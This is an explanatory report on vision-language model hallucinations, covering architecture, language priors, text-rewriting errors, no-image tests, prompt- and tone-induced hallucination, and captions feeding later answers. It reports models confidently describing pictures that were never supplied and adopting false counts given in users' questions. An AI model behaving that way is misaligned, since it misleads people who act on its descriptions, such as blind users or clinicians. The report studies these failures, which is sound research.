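# Vision-language models in real use, and what follows when they describe things that are not there

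## What vision-language models do and how a wrong description reaches a decision

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can answer a question about a photograph or write a caption for it. Some papers call it a "multimodal large language model". Early systems did one job each, such as captioning or answering questions, and learned from fairly small sets of pictures. Modern VLMs learn from millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web, and they generate text using a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants. One model can therefore caption a photo, read a sign in it and follow instructions about it.

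People have since begun to act on what VLMs write. A blind person photographs a packet with a phone to find out what is inside. A home camera sends its owner a sentence about who is at the door. Other VLMs draft reports on medical scans or read a computer screen so that a program can click on it. Some cars run a related type of model, the vision-language-action model, which outputs a planned path with or without words. The reader often relies on the text alone, being unable to see the picture or having no time to look. If the text mentions something that is not there, or leaves out something that is, the reader may act on the mistake. Most such mistakes are accidents, but some are caused by a person who wants the model to get the scene wrong. "Security" here covers both.

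### From pixels to words

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical VLM as a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model, connected in that order. *MS-Resampler* (2026) finds that several well-known models share this pipeline despite their differences.

The encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. It cuts the image into small squares, called patches, each of which starts as the red, green and blue values of its pixels. The encoder multiplies those values by a matrix of learned weights and adds a code for the patch's position, which gives one vector per patch. Vo's textbook on these models, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), describes the next step, in which a stack of "self-attention" layers updates every vector with information from all the others. A patch of plain white ceramic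 can then have a vector that reflects the mug around it. Researchers call the finished vectors visual tokens, by analogy with the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a language model processes.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image, patch and grid sizes for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The encoder receives an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14, which produces a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until a grid of 16 by 16 remains. That leaves 256 visual tokens, one for every square of 56 by 56 pixels. In a photograph of an open refrigerator, the label on a small yogurt cup might fill about one such square. The flavour on the label is not necessarily lost, since the self-attention layers have already spread information among the vectors before the averaging.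 But the model has the same 256 tokens whether the photograph shows a blank wall or a shelf of medicine bottles. Vo notes that designers can choose smaller patches to capture finer detail, but this requires more computation.

The projector converts the encoder's vectors into the language model's format. This is necessary because the two kinds of vector may differ in length, and a number in one has no meaning in the other. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open VLM whose projector was a single matrix: H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output, W is the matrix and H is the result in the language model's format. They first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained W and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of instructions and responses about pictures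 for the chatbot version. Other designs connect the encoder and the language model in more complex ways. Flamingo, an earlier VLM, feeds the visual tokens into extra layers inside the language model. *MS-Resampler* points out that in designs that keep both the encoder and the language model frozen, the projector determines which visual information reaches the language model at all.

The language model does the writing. It receives the visual tokens along with the tokens of the question and produces a continuation, one token at a time. Vo writes the rule as

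p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Here v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the words of the answer. Each new word depends on the picture and all the words before it. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. When it draws at random, the same photograph and question can produce different answers.

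### Why the text stays fluent when the picture is weak

The probabilities at each step add up to one, so the model always produces some token, and the formula has no separate outcome for "no evidence". A VLM can write that the label is too blurred to read, which researchers call abstention, but only if training has made those words likely at that point.

Suppose the label is blurred, and the visual tokens fit a dozen flavours about equally well. The preceding words still narrow the choice. Even without a picture, "yogurt" is a likely next word after "a small cup of blueberry". This expectation, which comes from the question and the model's training text, is the language prior. Grounding, by contrast, is the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows. The language model produces fluent sentences even when grounding fails, so a description of a blurred photograph can sound just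 as confident as a description of a clear one.

A high score on questions about images is weak evidence of grounding until someone has run a no-image test, which gives the model the same questions without the pictures to find out how much of the score depended on them. Liu and colleagues reported a result close to such a test on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some of which come with an image. On the questions with an image, LLaVA scored 88.00%, people scored 87.50%, and a version of GPT-4 that took only text scored 70.75%. Some of GPT-4's correct answers were lucky guesses, and the researchers note that some of the questions do not need their image. Still, GPT-4 came within 18 points of LLaVA even though it often abstained because the image was missing, which lowered its score.

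*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) lists strong language priors as a possible cause of false descriptions, along with noisy training data and poor alignment between vision and language. It does not estimate how much each contributes.

Training can also teach a model to sound like an eyewitness. Liu and colleagues used text-only models (ChatGPT and GPT-4) to write the questions and answers in LLaVA's 158,000 training examples. These models worked from human captions and coordinates marking where objects were, without the photographs, yet the conversations they wrote had to sound "as if the assistant is seeing the image". LLaVA dates from 2023, so its training doesn't tell us how companies train VLMs in 2026. It does show that a model can learn to sound like someone looking at a picture from text that was written without access to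 the picture.

### Four ways to get a refrigerator wrong

The same researchers tested LLaVA on a photograph of a full refrigerator whose contents annotators had described in detail. The contents included a box of strawberries on the left and three yogurts on the right: a large Fage non-fat, a small Fage blueberry, and another small cup whose brand and flavour the annotators could not make out. LLaVA answered yes when asked whether the refrigerator held strawberry-flavoured yogurt.

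The picture contained strawberries and yogurt, and the model combined them into an object that was not there. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", a collection of parts without the relations between them.

Other errors are easy to imagine in the same refrigerator (these examples are made up; only the strawberry yogurt is on record). The model could get an object's identity wrong, by describing the milk as a carton of orange juice, or an attribute wrong, by describing the green plastic box as blue. In both cases the object is there but misdescribed. If the model gives the yogurt's brand as "Page", it has misread a word as a more common one. It could also omit an object, for example by listing fruit, carrots and yogurt when asked for the contents, but not the milk.

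Omissions are harder to judge than other errors, because every caption leaves out nearly everything in the picture. An omission counts as an error only when the missing thing matters to the decision at hand. Someone writing a shopping list needs to know about the milk, but hardly anyone needs to know about the stack of sauce containers at the back.

Researchers classify these errors differently. Chen and colleagues sort errors about what the image shows by scale, into mistakes about objects (apples described as peaches), attributes (the colour or shape of a clock) and the scene (something on the left described as on the right). Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, collected 2,000 samples from eight VLMs, had people label them, and distinguished eight types of hallucination, including wrong reading, mistaken identity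 and wrong numbers. Neither scheme has a class for omission. Chen and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the input or with established knowledge, and a caption that leaves out the milk is consistent with both. On a benchmark that uses such a definition, a model can improve its score by saying less, but whether that makes it safer depends on what it leaves out.

"Semantic hallucination" has two senses in this literature. In the broad sense, it is a plausible statement about an image that the image does not support. In one line of research on text in photographs, it means only the misreading of written text as a more familiar word, like the "Page" above. From here on, this report uses the broad sense unless otherwise noted. If LLaVA had said that the unidentified small cup was peach yogurt, the statement would have been a hallucination even if it was correct, because nothing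 legible in the photograph supports it.

### From picture to action

A false description does no harm until someone or something relies on it. There are four steps from picture to consequence. *Capture* is the taking of the picture, including any blur, glare or bad framing. *Description* is the text the VLM produces. *Decision* is the choice a person, program or machine makes based on that text, usually called a downstream decision. *Action* is what then happens in the world. An error propagates when it passes from the description into the decision. Each step can be checked, but often isn't.

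Some arithmetic helps, with illustrative figures that come from no study. Suppose a VLM writes 1,000 descriptions, and 50 of them are wrong in a relevant detail. In 30 of those 50 cases the person or program would have done the same thing anyway. In the other 20 the error changes the decision. A check before the action catches 14 of the 20, and 6 wrong actions remain. As a formula:

1,000 × 5% × 40% × (1 − 70%) = 6

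The same system can get 5% of its descriptions wrong and have 0.6% of its descriptions lead to a wrong action, so a report that gives just one of these figures leaves out most of what a user would want to know. By the formula, any of three repairs would halve the rate of wrong actions to 0.3%: halving the number of wrong descriptions, halving the share of errors that change a decision, or improving the check so that it catches 85% of errors instead of 70%. Which repair is cheapest depends on the setting.

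| Link | Safeguard | What it changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Ask for another photo; better light; move the camera closer | Fewer than 50 wrong descriptions |
| Description | A better-grounded model; abstention when the image shows too little | Fewer than 50 wrong descriptions |
| Decision | A rule that needs a second source, such as a barcode, a map or a patient's record | Fewer than 20 changed decisions |
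| Before the action | A person who looks at the picture and can say stop | More than 14 catches |
| After the action | Limits on what the system may do; a way to undo it | The 6 remain, but do less damage |

The multiplication leaves out the check's false alarms. In the example, 980 decisions were unaffected by errors. If the check wrongly stops just 2% of them, it raises about 20 false alarms alongside 14 correct ones, and people who get more false alarms than real ones tend to stop paying attention. Abstention has a similar drawback, since a model that declines whenever a photo is imperfect will decline many questions it could have answered.

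Checking works much better on some errors than on others. A reviewer who has only the text may notice that an invented object is implausible, but has no way to notice an omission. Catching an omission requires someone to look at the picture, or another sensor to detect what the VLM left out.

The multiplication also treats the check's 70% as fixed, when it depends on which errors reach the check. The obvious cheap check is to ask the same model again or to ask a different one. That works if models make their mistakes at random. If a certain picture misleads them all, the second answer agrees with the first, and the error goes through looking as if it had been confirmed.

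### How well the best models perceive in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark that appeared on November 24, provides the best recent evidence on whether the mistakes are random. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One picture shows a group of coffee mugs, and the question is how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the question is what colour the third letter of each word is.

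Kelly and colleagues wrote candidate questions and kept one only if it was simple to explain, solvable with common sense or plain perception, and absurd for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries, in May and June 2026. The questions are therefore not a sample of ordinary requests. The models tested in the final benchmark included newer and stronger ones than those five.

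The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the variations change the wording, the objects or the layout. Under a stricter count, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all the variants correctly across repeated attempts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this count, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, and Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer. When Kelly and colleagues instead gave credit for success on any of several tries, all five reached 100%, so the leading models can do these tasks but don't do them every time. For some of the weaker models, the gap between the strict and lenient counts was much larger, up to 80.1 percentage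 points.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That is higher than the share of questions that include an image, which Rojas (2026) gives as 58% (316 of 544) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The largest groups of errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31%, and miscounted objects, at 23%. More reasoning time before the answer helped far less with these than with text and symbols. That would fit the mechanism described above, because extra reasoning produces more text, which cannot restore a detail missing from the visual tokens. However, Kelly and colleagues tested single answers without outside tools, and a system that can crop and enlarge part of the picture might well do better.

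The 2% to 4% failure rate is not a valid substitute for the 5% in the worked example. The questions were chosen because models had failed them, so they are harder for a VLM than most everyday requests, though a blurred photo from a moving phone may be harder still. Only the inconsistency carries over. When an error comes and goes between tries, asking the model again and comparing the answers is a reasonable check.

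Some errors repeat across attempts and across models. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (Elorian, 2026) presents a benchmark about things people take in from a scene without thinking, and it includes several questions that three leading models all got wrong. One photograph shows teams of horses pulling ploughs across a stubble field, and the question is whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, so the answer is yes, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered that they hang slack, on all three attempts. Another shows the crew of a light aircraft standing around it with its access panels open, and all three models took them for visitors on every attempt. Elorian picked these examples for display, so they don't show how common such errors are. But checking either answer by asking all three models three times each would have produced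 nine matching wrong answers.

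## Why models report words and details that are not in the picture

When several models make the same mistake about the same picture, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the picture contains writing, a better explanation is often that the models replaced the letters shown with a familiar word. For *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of signs so that MOTEL became MMOTEL and PULL became PULLa, but the models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". (This is a different Liu from the one who developed LLaVA.) The researchers use the term "semantic hallucination" narrowly, to mean this kind of error.

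### A test built from non-words

Older tests of reading text in photographs mostly contain clear, ordinary words, so a model can score well on them by reading half a word and guessing the rest. Liu and colleagues built TextHalu-Bench to prevent this. They picked 1,730 samples from public photo collections, looking especially for text whose meaning gives no clue to its spelling, such as isolated numbers, cut-off words and rare strings, though they also included some ordinary words. The photos come from business, industry, transport, public facilities and daily life, and many are hard to read because the contrast is low, the lettering is odd or something covers part of the text.

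Each model does two tasks. In "spotting" it lists every word it can see, and a word counts only if it matches the correct one in everything but capitalization. In "understanding" it answers a multiple-choice question about the text, with up to three wrong options. A wrong option may contain lookalike characters, resemble the right word ("apole" for "apple") or come from elsewhere in the same photo.

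The score is the average F1 over the two tasks. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model gave). Suppose a sign has four words and the model lists five, three of them correctly. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, or 67 on the benchmark's scale. Invented words lower precision and omitted words lower recall, so a model can't improve its score just by saying less.

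People scored 96.8. Of the 13 models, GPT-4o scored 45.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2, while the open models ranged from 21.4 (LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision) to 48.3 (a small version of Qwen2.5-VL). Mini-Monkey, whose language model has only 1.8 billion parameters, also beat GPT-4o, with 46.5. Rewriting doesn't account for the whole gap between models and people. A model loses the same points whether it turned a clear non-word into a word or couldn't make out the letters. The edited motel sign is clearer evidence of rewriting, because the wrong answer there is exactly the familiar word.

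### Where the right letters lose out

The tendency to read real words on a sign comes from the language model, so Liu and colleagues looked for the error there. The language model is a stack of layers, each of which revises the vectors from the layer below. Normally only the last layer's vectors go through the output step, which turns them into word probabilities. A researcher can put an earlier layer's vectors through the same step to see roughly what the model would write if it stopped there.

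The researchers took wrong answers, found the first token that departed from the true text, and computed a score for every layer:

S = P(wrong token) / (P(wrong token) + P(right token))

S is near 1 when a layer favours the wrong token and near 0 when it favours what is on the sign. S varied considerably between layers, and some middle layers were more likely to get the token right.

They then examined each layer's attention weights, which set how much information each token takes from every other token. For each layer, they added up the weights between image tokens and calculated what share fell on the part of the picture containing the text. Layers with a larger share tended to have a lower S. For Mini-Monkey and Qwen2.5-VL, on three sets of questions, the rank correlation was between −0.68 and −0.80, where −1 would mean that ranking the layers by share gave the exact reverse of ranking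 them by S.

The proposed mechanism is that attention drifts away from the text in some layers, and the model fills in the word from its language prior. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't establish the cause, because both quantities might depend on something else, such as the layer's depth.

### Borrowing from a better-grounded layer

The remedy uses the same idea and needs no retraining. Its first part, ZoomText, finds the text without anyone marking it. It takes the last layer's attention weights from the words of the question to each image token, averages them, and keeps the 128 image tokens with the highest averages. These tend to include tokens for signs and packaging. Some of the 128 don't correspond to text, because models also use certain image tokens to store general information about the scene, whatever those patches show. ZoomText therefore compares the attention among the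 128 tokens in the first and last layers and removes tokens for which it hardly changes.

The second part, Grounded Layer Correction, picks the layer with the largest share of attention on the remaining region. It mixes a little of that layer into the last one, just before the output step:

mixed vector = 0.9 × last layer + 0.1 × best-grounded layer

Take a soap bottle with the misprint LEMOM on its label. The probabilities here are invented, and the example treats single letters as tokens. The model has written LEMO and has to choose the next letter. At the last layer, N has a probability of 0.50 and M has 0.45, so without help the model writes LEMON. At the best-grounded layer, N has 0.10 and M has 0.80. If the output step is the simple one in the researchers' formula, mixing the vectors mixes the logarithms of the odds:

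0.9 × ln(0.50/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.80) = 0.095 − 0.208 = −0.113

The result is negative, so M is now ahead and the model writes LEMOM. If the last layer had favored N more strongly, with 0.60 for N and 0.30 for M, the result would be 0.624 − 0.208 = 0.416, and the model would still write LEMON. With a weight of 0.1, the correction mostly helps when the two letters are nearly tied.

With a weight of 0.1, Qwen2.5-VL's score on TextHalu-Bench rose from 48.3 to 53.8, but with a weight of 0.8 it fell to 27.2. Mini-Monkey's score rose from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT, which was already poor at reading text, went from 27.9 to 28.5. In a timing test on Qwen2.5-VL, the method took about a third longer than the unmodified model.

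The choice of layer mattered less than the theory suggests. When Liu and colleagues mixed in a randomly chosen layer of Qwen2.5-VL, the model scored 53.1, so selecting the layer accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.5 points gained. Selection helped more with ordinary text. On TextVQA, where most answers are real words, the random layer lowered the score slightly, from 79.1 to 78.9, while the selected layer raised it to 80.3. Perhaps any earlier layer reduces the model's bias toward familiar words, and the attention measure mainly helps to find one that doesn't hurt performance on other tasks.

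Showing the model its first answer and telling it to check that answer against the picture did almost nothing to reduce this kind of error. Scores rose by 0.3 points for Mini-Monkey and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-VL.

Correcting the spelling on a soap bottle does little harm, but an unusual letter in a serial number, a surname or the name of a medicine may be the one that matters. Medicine names are a particular concern when blind people rely on phone assistants to read them.

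### Newer models on clean print

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models, and later scores on TextHalu-Bench aren't always comparable. For instance, *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) uses accuracy and text similarity instead of F1. The best newer evidence on rewriting comes from a different test. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, then asked 15 systems to transcribe them. They rendered every page in clean, legible type, so blur can't explain any errors.

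In one condition they shuffled the inner letters of English words, turning "standard" into "sdanartd", and counted how often a system wrote the original word instead:

| System | Shuffled words restored to the original |
|---|---|
| Traditional text recognition (Tesseract, docTR) | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.00% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.35% |
| olmOCR-2-7B, a VLM specialised in documents | 58.63% |

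Lee and colleagues attribute rewriting to the language prior. This fits the behaviour of traditional systems, which recognise text character by character and never rewrite it. But the strength of the prior can't fully explain rewriting, because Gemini-3-Flash surely has a more capable language model than Qwen3.5-4B, and it rewrote nothing. Training can evidently teach a model to leave odd words unchanged.

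Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, rewrote an altered word only when its final-layer representation of that word stayed close to that of the original. It rewrote up to 10% of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Shuffling also raised the model's error rate on unaltered words to 7.3 times its level on clean pages.

Models are also inconsistent about what they rewrite. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, gives the example of Qwen 3.6, which corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. A reader who sees one original error preserved can't conclude that the rest of the transcript is faithful.

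Gemini-3-Flash's 0% is encouraging for clean documents, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a crumpled packet in a dim kitchen. There the letters are unclear, so the model would be filling in missing text rather than overriding legible text.

### Taking the picture away

Writing in pictures is convenient for studying language priors because the right answer is a definite string of letters. Most questions don't have such an answer, and the no-image test is more general.

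In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the test on four leading models of late 2025 and six benchmarks, dividing the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GPT-5.1 got 829 right (47.9%) without the pictures and 76.0% with them, a ratio of 0.63. Across all benchmarks, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The ratio somewhat overstates the role of language priors, since random guessing among four options gives 25%.

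The result also depends on how the tester removes the picture. On three benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues either left the picture out without telling GPT-5.1 or said it was missing and asked for a guess. The model scored lower on all three when it was asked to guess. Benchmark designers often use the guessing version to weed out questions that can be answered without the picture, so they will miss some of them.

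A failed upload also removes the picture silently. The researchers wrote 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist and put them to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models should have declined to answer every question, but on average they described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

A model can score high without pictures because the questions are guessable, and still use the pictures when it has them. The researchers deleted every MMMU-Pro question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro or Gemini-2.5-Pro had answered correctly without its picture, which left 428. With the pictures, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of these right and Gemini-3-Pro got 72.8%, so both models must have used the pictures for many of the questions.

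The test also doesn't show how a model reached an answer that stays the same without the picture. The model may have worked it out from the question, or it may have formed something like a false picture internally. Based on activity inside two open models, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Mirage Probes* that both happen. If they are right, rewriting the questions to remove clues would help only with answers worked out from the question.

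Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, apply the test to single words. At each step they compute

Δ = log P(word, with the image) − log P(word, with the image blanked out)

A Δ near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the word without the image. In descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, Δ averaged 0.39 in the first half and 0.07 in the second, which means the image made words about 1.5 times as likely in the first half but only 1.07 times as likely in the second. As a description gets longer, each new word depends more on the words before it. Δ is a weak detector of individual errors, though. It ranked a hallucinated word as less grounded than a correct one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. LLaVA-1.5 is also a small model from 2023, and stronger models may keep using the image for longer.

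### When the question supplies the detail

The model continues a text that includes the user's question, so a careless question can introduce a false detail. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on three open models of about 7 billion parameters, using only pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly. The requests for descriptions then overstated the number of objects, as in "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. With two to four objects in the picture, the models went along with the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four, the figure approached 80% to 90%. In one case, a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

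The models had already been less confident in the larger counts, which fits the idea that they rely more on text when visual evidence is weak. The researchers also found that a few attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within a layer, did most of the copying. Disabling three heads in one model and ten in each of the others cut the share of answers that repeated the false number from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the models still counted about as well as before. This intervention is stronger evidence of a cause than the correlation in the sign-reading study.

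Two further studies, largely from the same group, left out the false number and used more forceful wording instead. The first is *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), and the second, larger one is *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Both use Ghost-100, a set of synthetic pictures in which the detail asked about is missing or unreadable, such as the name on a badge or the time on a clock. For badges and clocks, the wording has five levels. For a badge, level 1 asks whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no. Level 2 is "Please attempt to transcribe the name printed on the badge." Level 4 tells the model that it is required to provide the name, and level 5 demands it immediately, without refusal or explanation.

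| | Hong and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 600, in six categories | 800, in eight categories |
| What is missing | Readable text or a readable time | The same, plus objects that the scene leads one to expect |
| Models | Three, open-weight | Nine, open-weight |
| Who decides what is a hallucination | People | Fixed rules, with a list of words that really are visible |
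| Main finding | No steady rise with pressure | A rise in susceptible models, little or none in others |

In the first study, hallucination rose sharply from level 1 to level 2 in all three models. The rate later dropped at level 3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, level 4 for Qwen2-VL-7B and level 5 for MiniCPM-V 2.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that harsh wording triggers refusals learned in safety training. Consistent with this, in one of their examples a model at level 5 declined to give the name on a badge because doing so might compromise privacy. That counts as a correct response, although the model never said that the name was unreadable.

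In the second study, DeepSeek-VL-7B's rate rose from 38.62% at level 1 to 63.75% at level 5, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 21.38% to 37.62%. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.12% and 14.62% throughout. Gemma-4-E4B rose from 1.50% to 13.50% at level 3, then fell to 0.12% at level 5, the kind of curve the first study describes.

The two findings conflict less than their summaries do. One describes how a rate changes along the way, while the other mostly compares where it starts and ends, and a rate can fall partway but still end higher than it began. Only Qwen3-VL-8B appears in both studies, so differences in how companies train their models to refuse could explain much of the remaining conflict. The second study also added new tasks and replaced human judges with rules.

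Neither study isolates the effect of tone as well as intended. Going from level 1 to level 2 replaces a yes/no question with a transcription task, so the sharp rise at that point may have little to do with pressure. In the second study's questions about missing objects, the upper levels tell the model to answer PRESENT when it is unsure, and the study counts a model as hallucinating even if it is only following that instruction. An automated check by Jiang and colleagues found that 83 of the 800 pictures didn't meet the design, including 22% of those in which a person's behaviour implies the missing object, but the main results include all 800. Their averages are also inconsistent (DeepSeek-VL's is 61.80% in the text and 52.18% in the table), so the direction of the curves is more reliable than their height. Neither study tested a closed model, so they don't show how the leading systems respond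 to pressure.

The yes/no question at level 1 suggests a simple safeguard: a program could ask it first and stop if the model answers no. In one published example, a model answered "No" when asked whether the name on a badge was clearly visible, then at level 3 transcribed it as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC". But in Ghost-100 the right response is always some form of no, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Testing the safeguard would also require asking the same question about badges that people can read.

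## What a false caption does to the model's next answer

Many systems give a VLM's description of an image back to the model with a second question. The model then answers with both the picture and the description in its context, so an error in the description can carry over into the answer. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) presented an early systematic measurement of this problem and a method to reduce it.

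By contrast, *HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that models answered more accurately on several image tasks after a hallucinated caption than after a faithful one. The researchers use "post-hallucination reasoning" to mean what a model does once a hallucination has entered its context.

### One picture, two captions

A generator model first writes several captions for the same picture. Its prompt contains a role, such as "You are an expert dermatoscopist", and an instruction to describe the image. The captions differ because the model samples its words at random.

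Three detectors built on language models then judge each caption. One splits the caption into separate claims and checks each, another judges the caption as a whole, and the third paraphrases the caption to clarify its meaning before judging it. The majority verdict decides whether the caption counts as faithful or hallucinated, and the researchers keep only pairs with one of each.

Finally, a model answers a yes/no question about the picture. It does so with the picture alone, with the faithful caption added, and with the hallucinated caption added. The measured gap is

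Δ = accuracy with the hallucinated caption − accuracy with the faithful caption

Both captions come from the same generator, prompt and settings, so a consistent gap must come from whatever difference the detectors pick up between them. The table gives the results for four VLMs, with gaps in percentage points.

| Question | GPT-4o, faithful → hallucinated | GPT-4o gap | Claude 3 Sonnet gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash gap | Qwen-VL-Max gap |
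|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this skin lesion a melanoma? (ISIC) | 63.88% → 75.64% | +11.76 | +6.83 | +0.67 | +16.91 |
| Does this tomato leaf have early or late blight? (PlantVillage) | 62.73% → 77.41% | +14.68 | +17.22 | +8.27 | +9.82 |
| Will this robot grasp work? (Dex-Net) | 53.25% → 55.76% | +2.51 | +0.42 | +1.27 | +2.58 |
| Varied questions about everyday scenes (GQA) | 71.36% → 74.22% | +2.86 | −0.99 | +0.46 | −1.98 |

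He and colleagues tested seven language models on five text-only tasks. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 35 combinations of model and task and fell in 15. GPT-4o gained 6.66 points and o3 lost 13.80 when predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) had already found that hallucinated descriptions of molecules could improve such predictions.

The researchers attribute this to pictures often showing too little to settle the question. A faithful caption repeats what is visible, while a speculative one gives the model a hypothesis it can use. In one of their examples, the faithful caption mentioned a lesion's asymmetry and irregular border, and the model wrongly answered that it was malignant. The hallucinated caption added a detail about blood vessels that suggested seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, and the model correctly answered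 "benign".

To test whether such details matter, they took cases where a caption with hallucinated words had led to a right answer and the faithful caption to a wrong one, then masked the hallucinated words. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 38% for skin lesions and 70% for tomato leaves. Accuracy started that high only because they had selected cases with right answers, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. A fair test would also mask the hallucinated words in captions that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

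Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical VLM, on skin images. Adding a description of each possible diagnosis to the prompt raised accuracy on one dataset from 46.22% to 52.23%. Attaching the same descriptions to the wrong diagnoses cut it to 15.64%. The descriptions were of diseases in general, not the picture, so the comparison with captions is indirect, but the result suggests that broader or more varied text doesn't help unless it is also correct.

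### What the labels might be measuring

When He and colleagues replaced the detectors' labels with random ones, the gaps shrank to between 0.17 and 1.23 points. The detectors' labels therefore reflect some real difference between captions, but that difference may not be whether the captions are false.

*HIVE* counts unverifiable claims as hallucinations even when they are true. In the tomato-leaf example, both captions mentioned darkened edges, but the hallucinated one linked them to late blight, which was the correct diagnosis. If the detectors tend to reject captions that name a diagnosis, the "faithful" captions will be the vague ones, and Δ will partly measure the value of the model's own first guess. That would also fit the small effects on GQA, where the questions vary and the generator writes its caption without seeing them. *HIVE* doesn't match captions for specificity, so it can't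 rule out this explanation.

The detectors also make mistakes. They were right 81.76% of the time on TruthfulQA, a text benchmark built around common misconceptions, and 83.72% of the time on 180 hand-labelled captions, of which only 80 came from image tasks. If the second figure holds for both kinds of caption and the errors are independent, both labels are right in about 70% of pairs (0.8372²). Random mislabelling would make the gap look smaller than it is, so it can't explain the gains, though a consistent bias against specific captions could.

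The results tables also leave out the accuracy with no caption, so they don't show whether the hallucinated captions helped or the faithful ones hurt. Someone deciding whether to add a captioning step would need to know which.

The gap varies widely with temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For skin lesions, it was +9.26 points at temperature 0, −5.05 at 0.3, +11.76 at 0.6 (the temperature used for the main results) and +3.70 at 0.9. It also varies unevenly with model size. The gap was −6.22 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, +9.39 for the 32-billion version and −4.93 for the 72-billion version. The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of speculation works best, but the gap changes sign twice across the four temperatures, so it could equally be unstable.

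There is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the wording of one prompt. The gap stayed positive under two rewordings of the prompts, for both GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet on skin lesions and leaves. GPT-4o also gained an average of 4.46 points on MMStar and 3.18 on MMBench, two general image benchmarks. But the VLMs in the study are several generations behind those of late 2026.

### Higher accuracy, more missed melanomas

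Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, but missing a melanoma is much worse than raising a false alarm about a mole. Suppose a clinic has photographs of 1,000 lesions, 100 of them melanomas. The numbers below are invented, though the accuracies are close to GPT-4o's in *HIVE*.

| | Faithful caption | Hallucinated caption |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 100 | 85 | 60 |
| Harmless lesions recognised, out of 900 | 555 | 696 |
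| Accuracy | 64.0% | 75.6% |
| Missed melanomas | 15 | 40 |
| False alarms | 345 | 204 |

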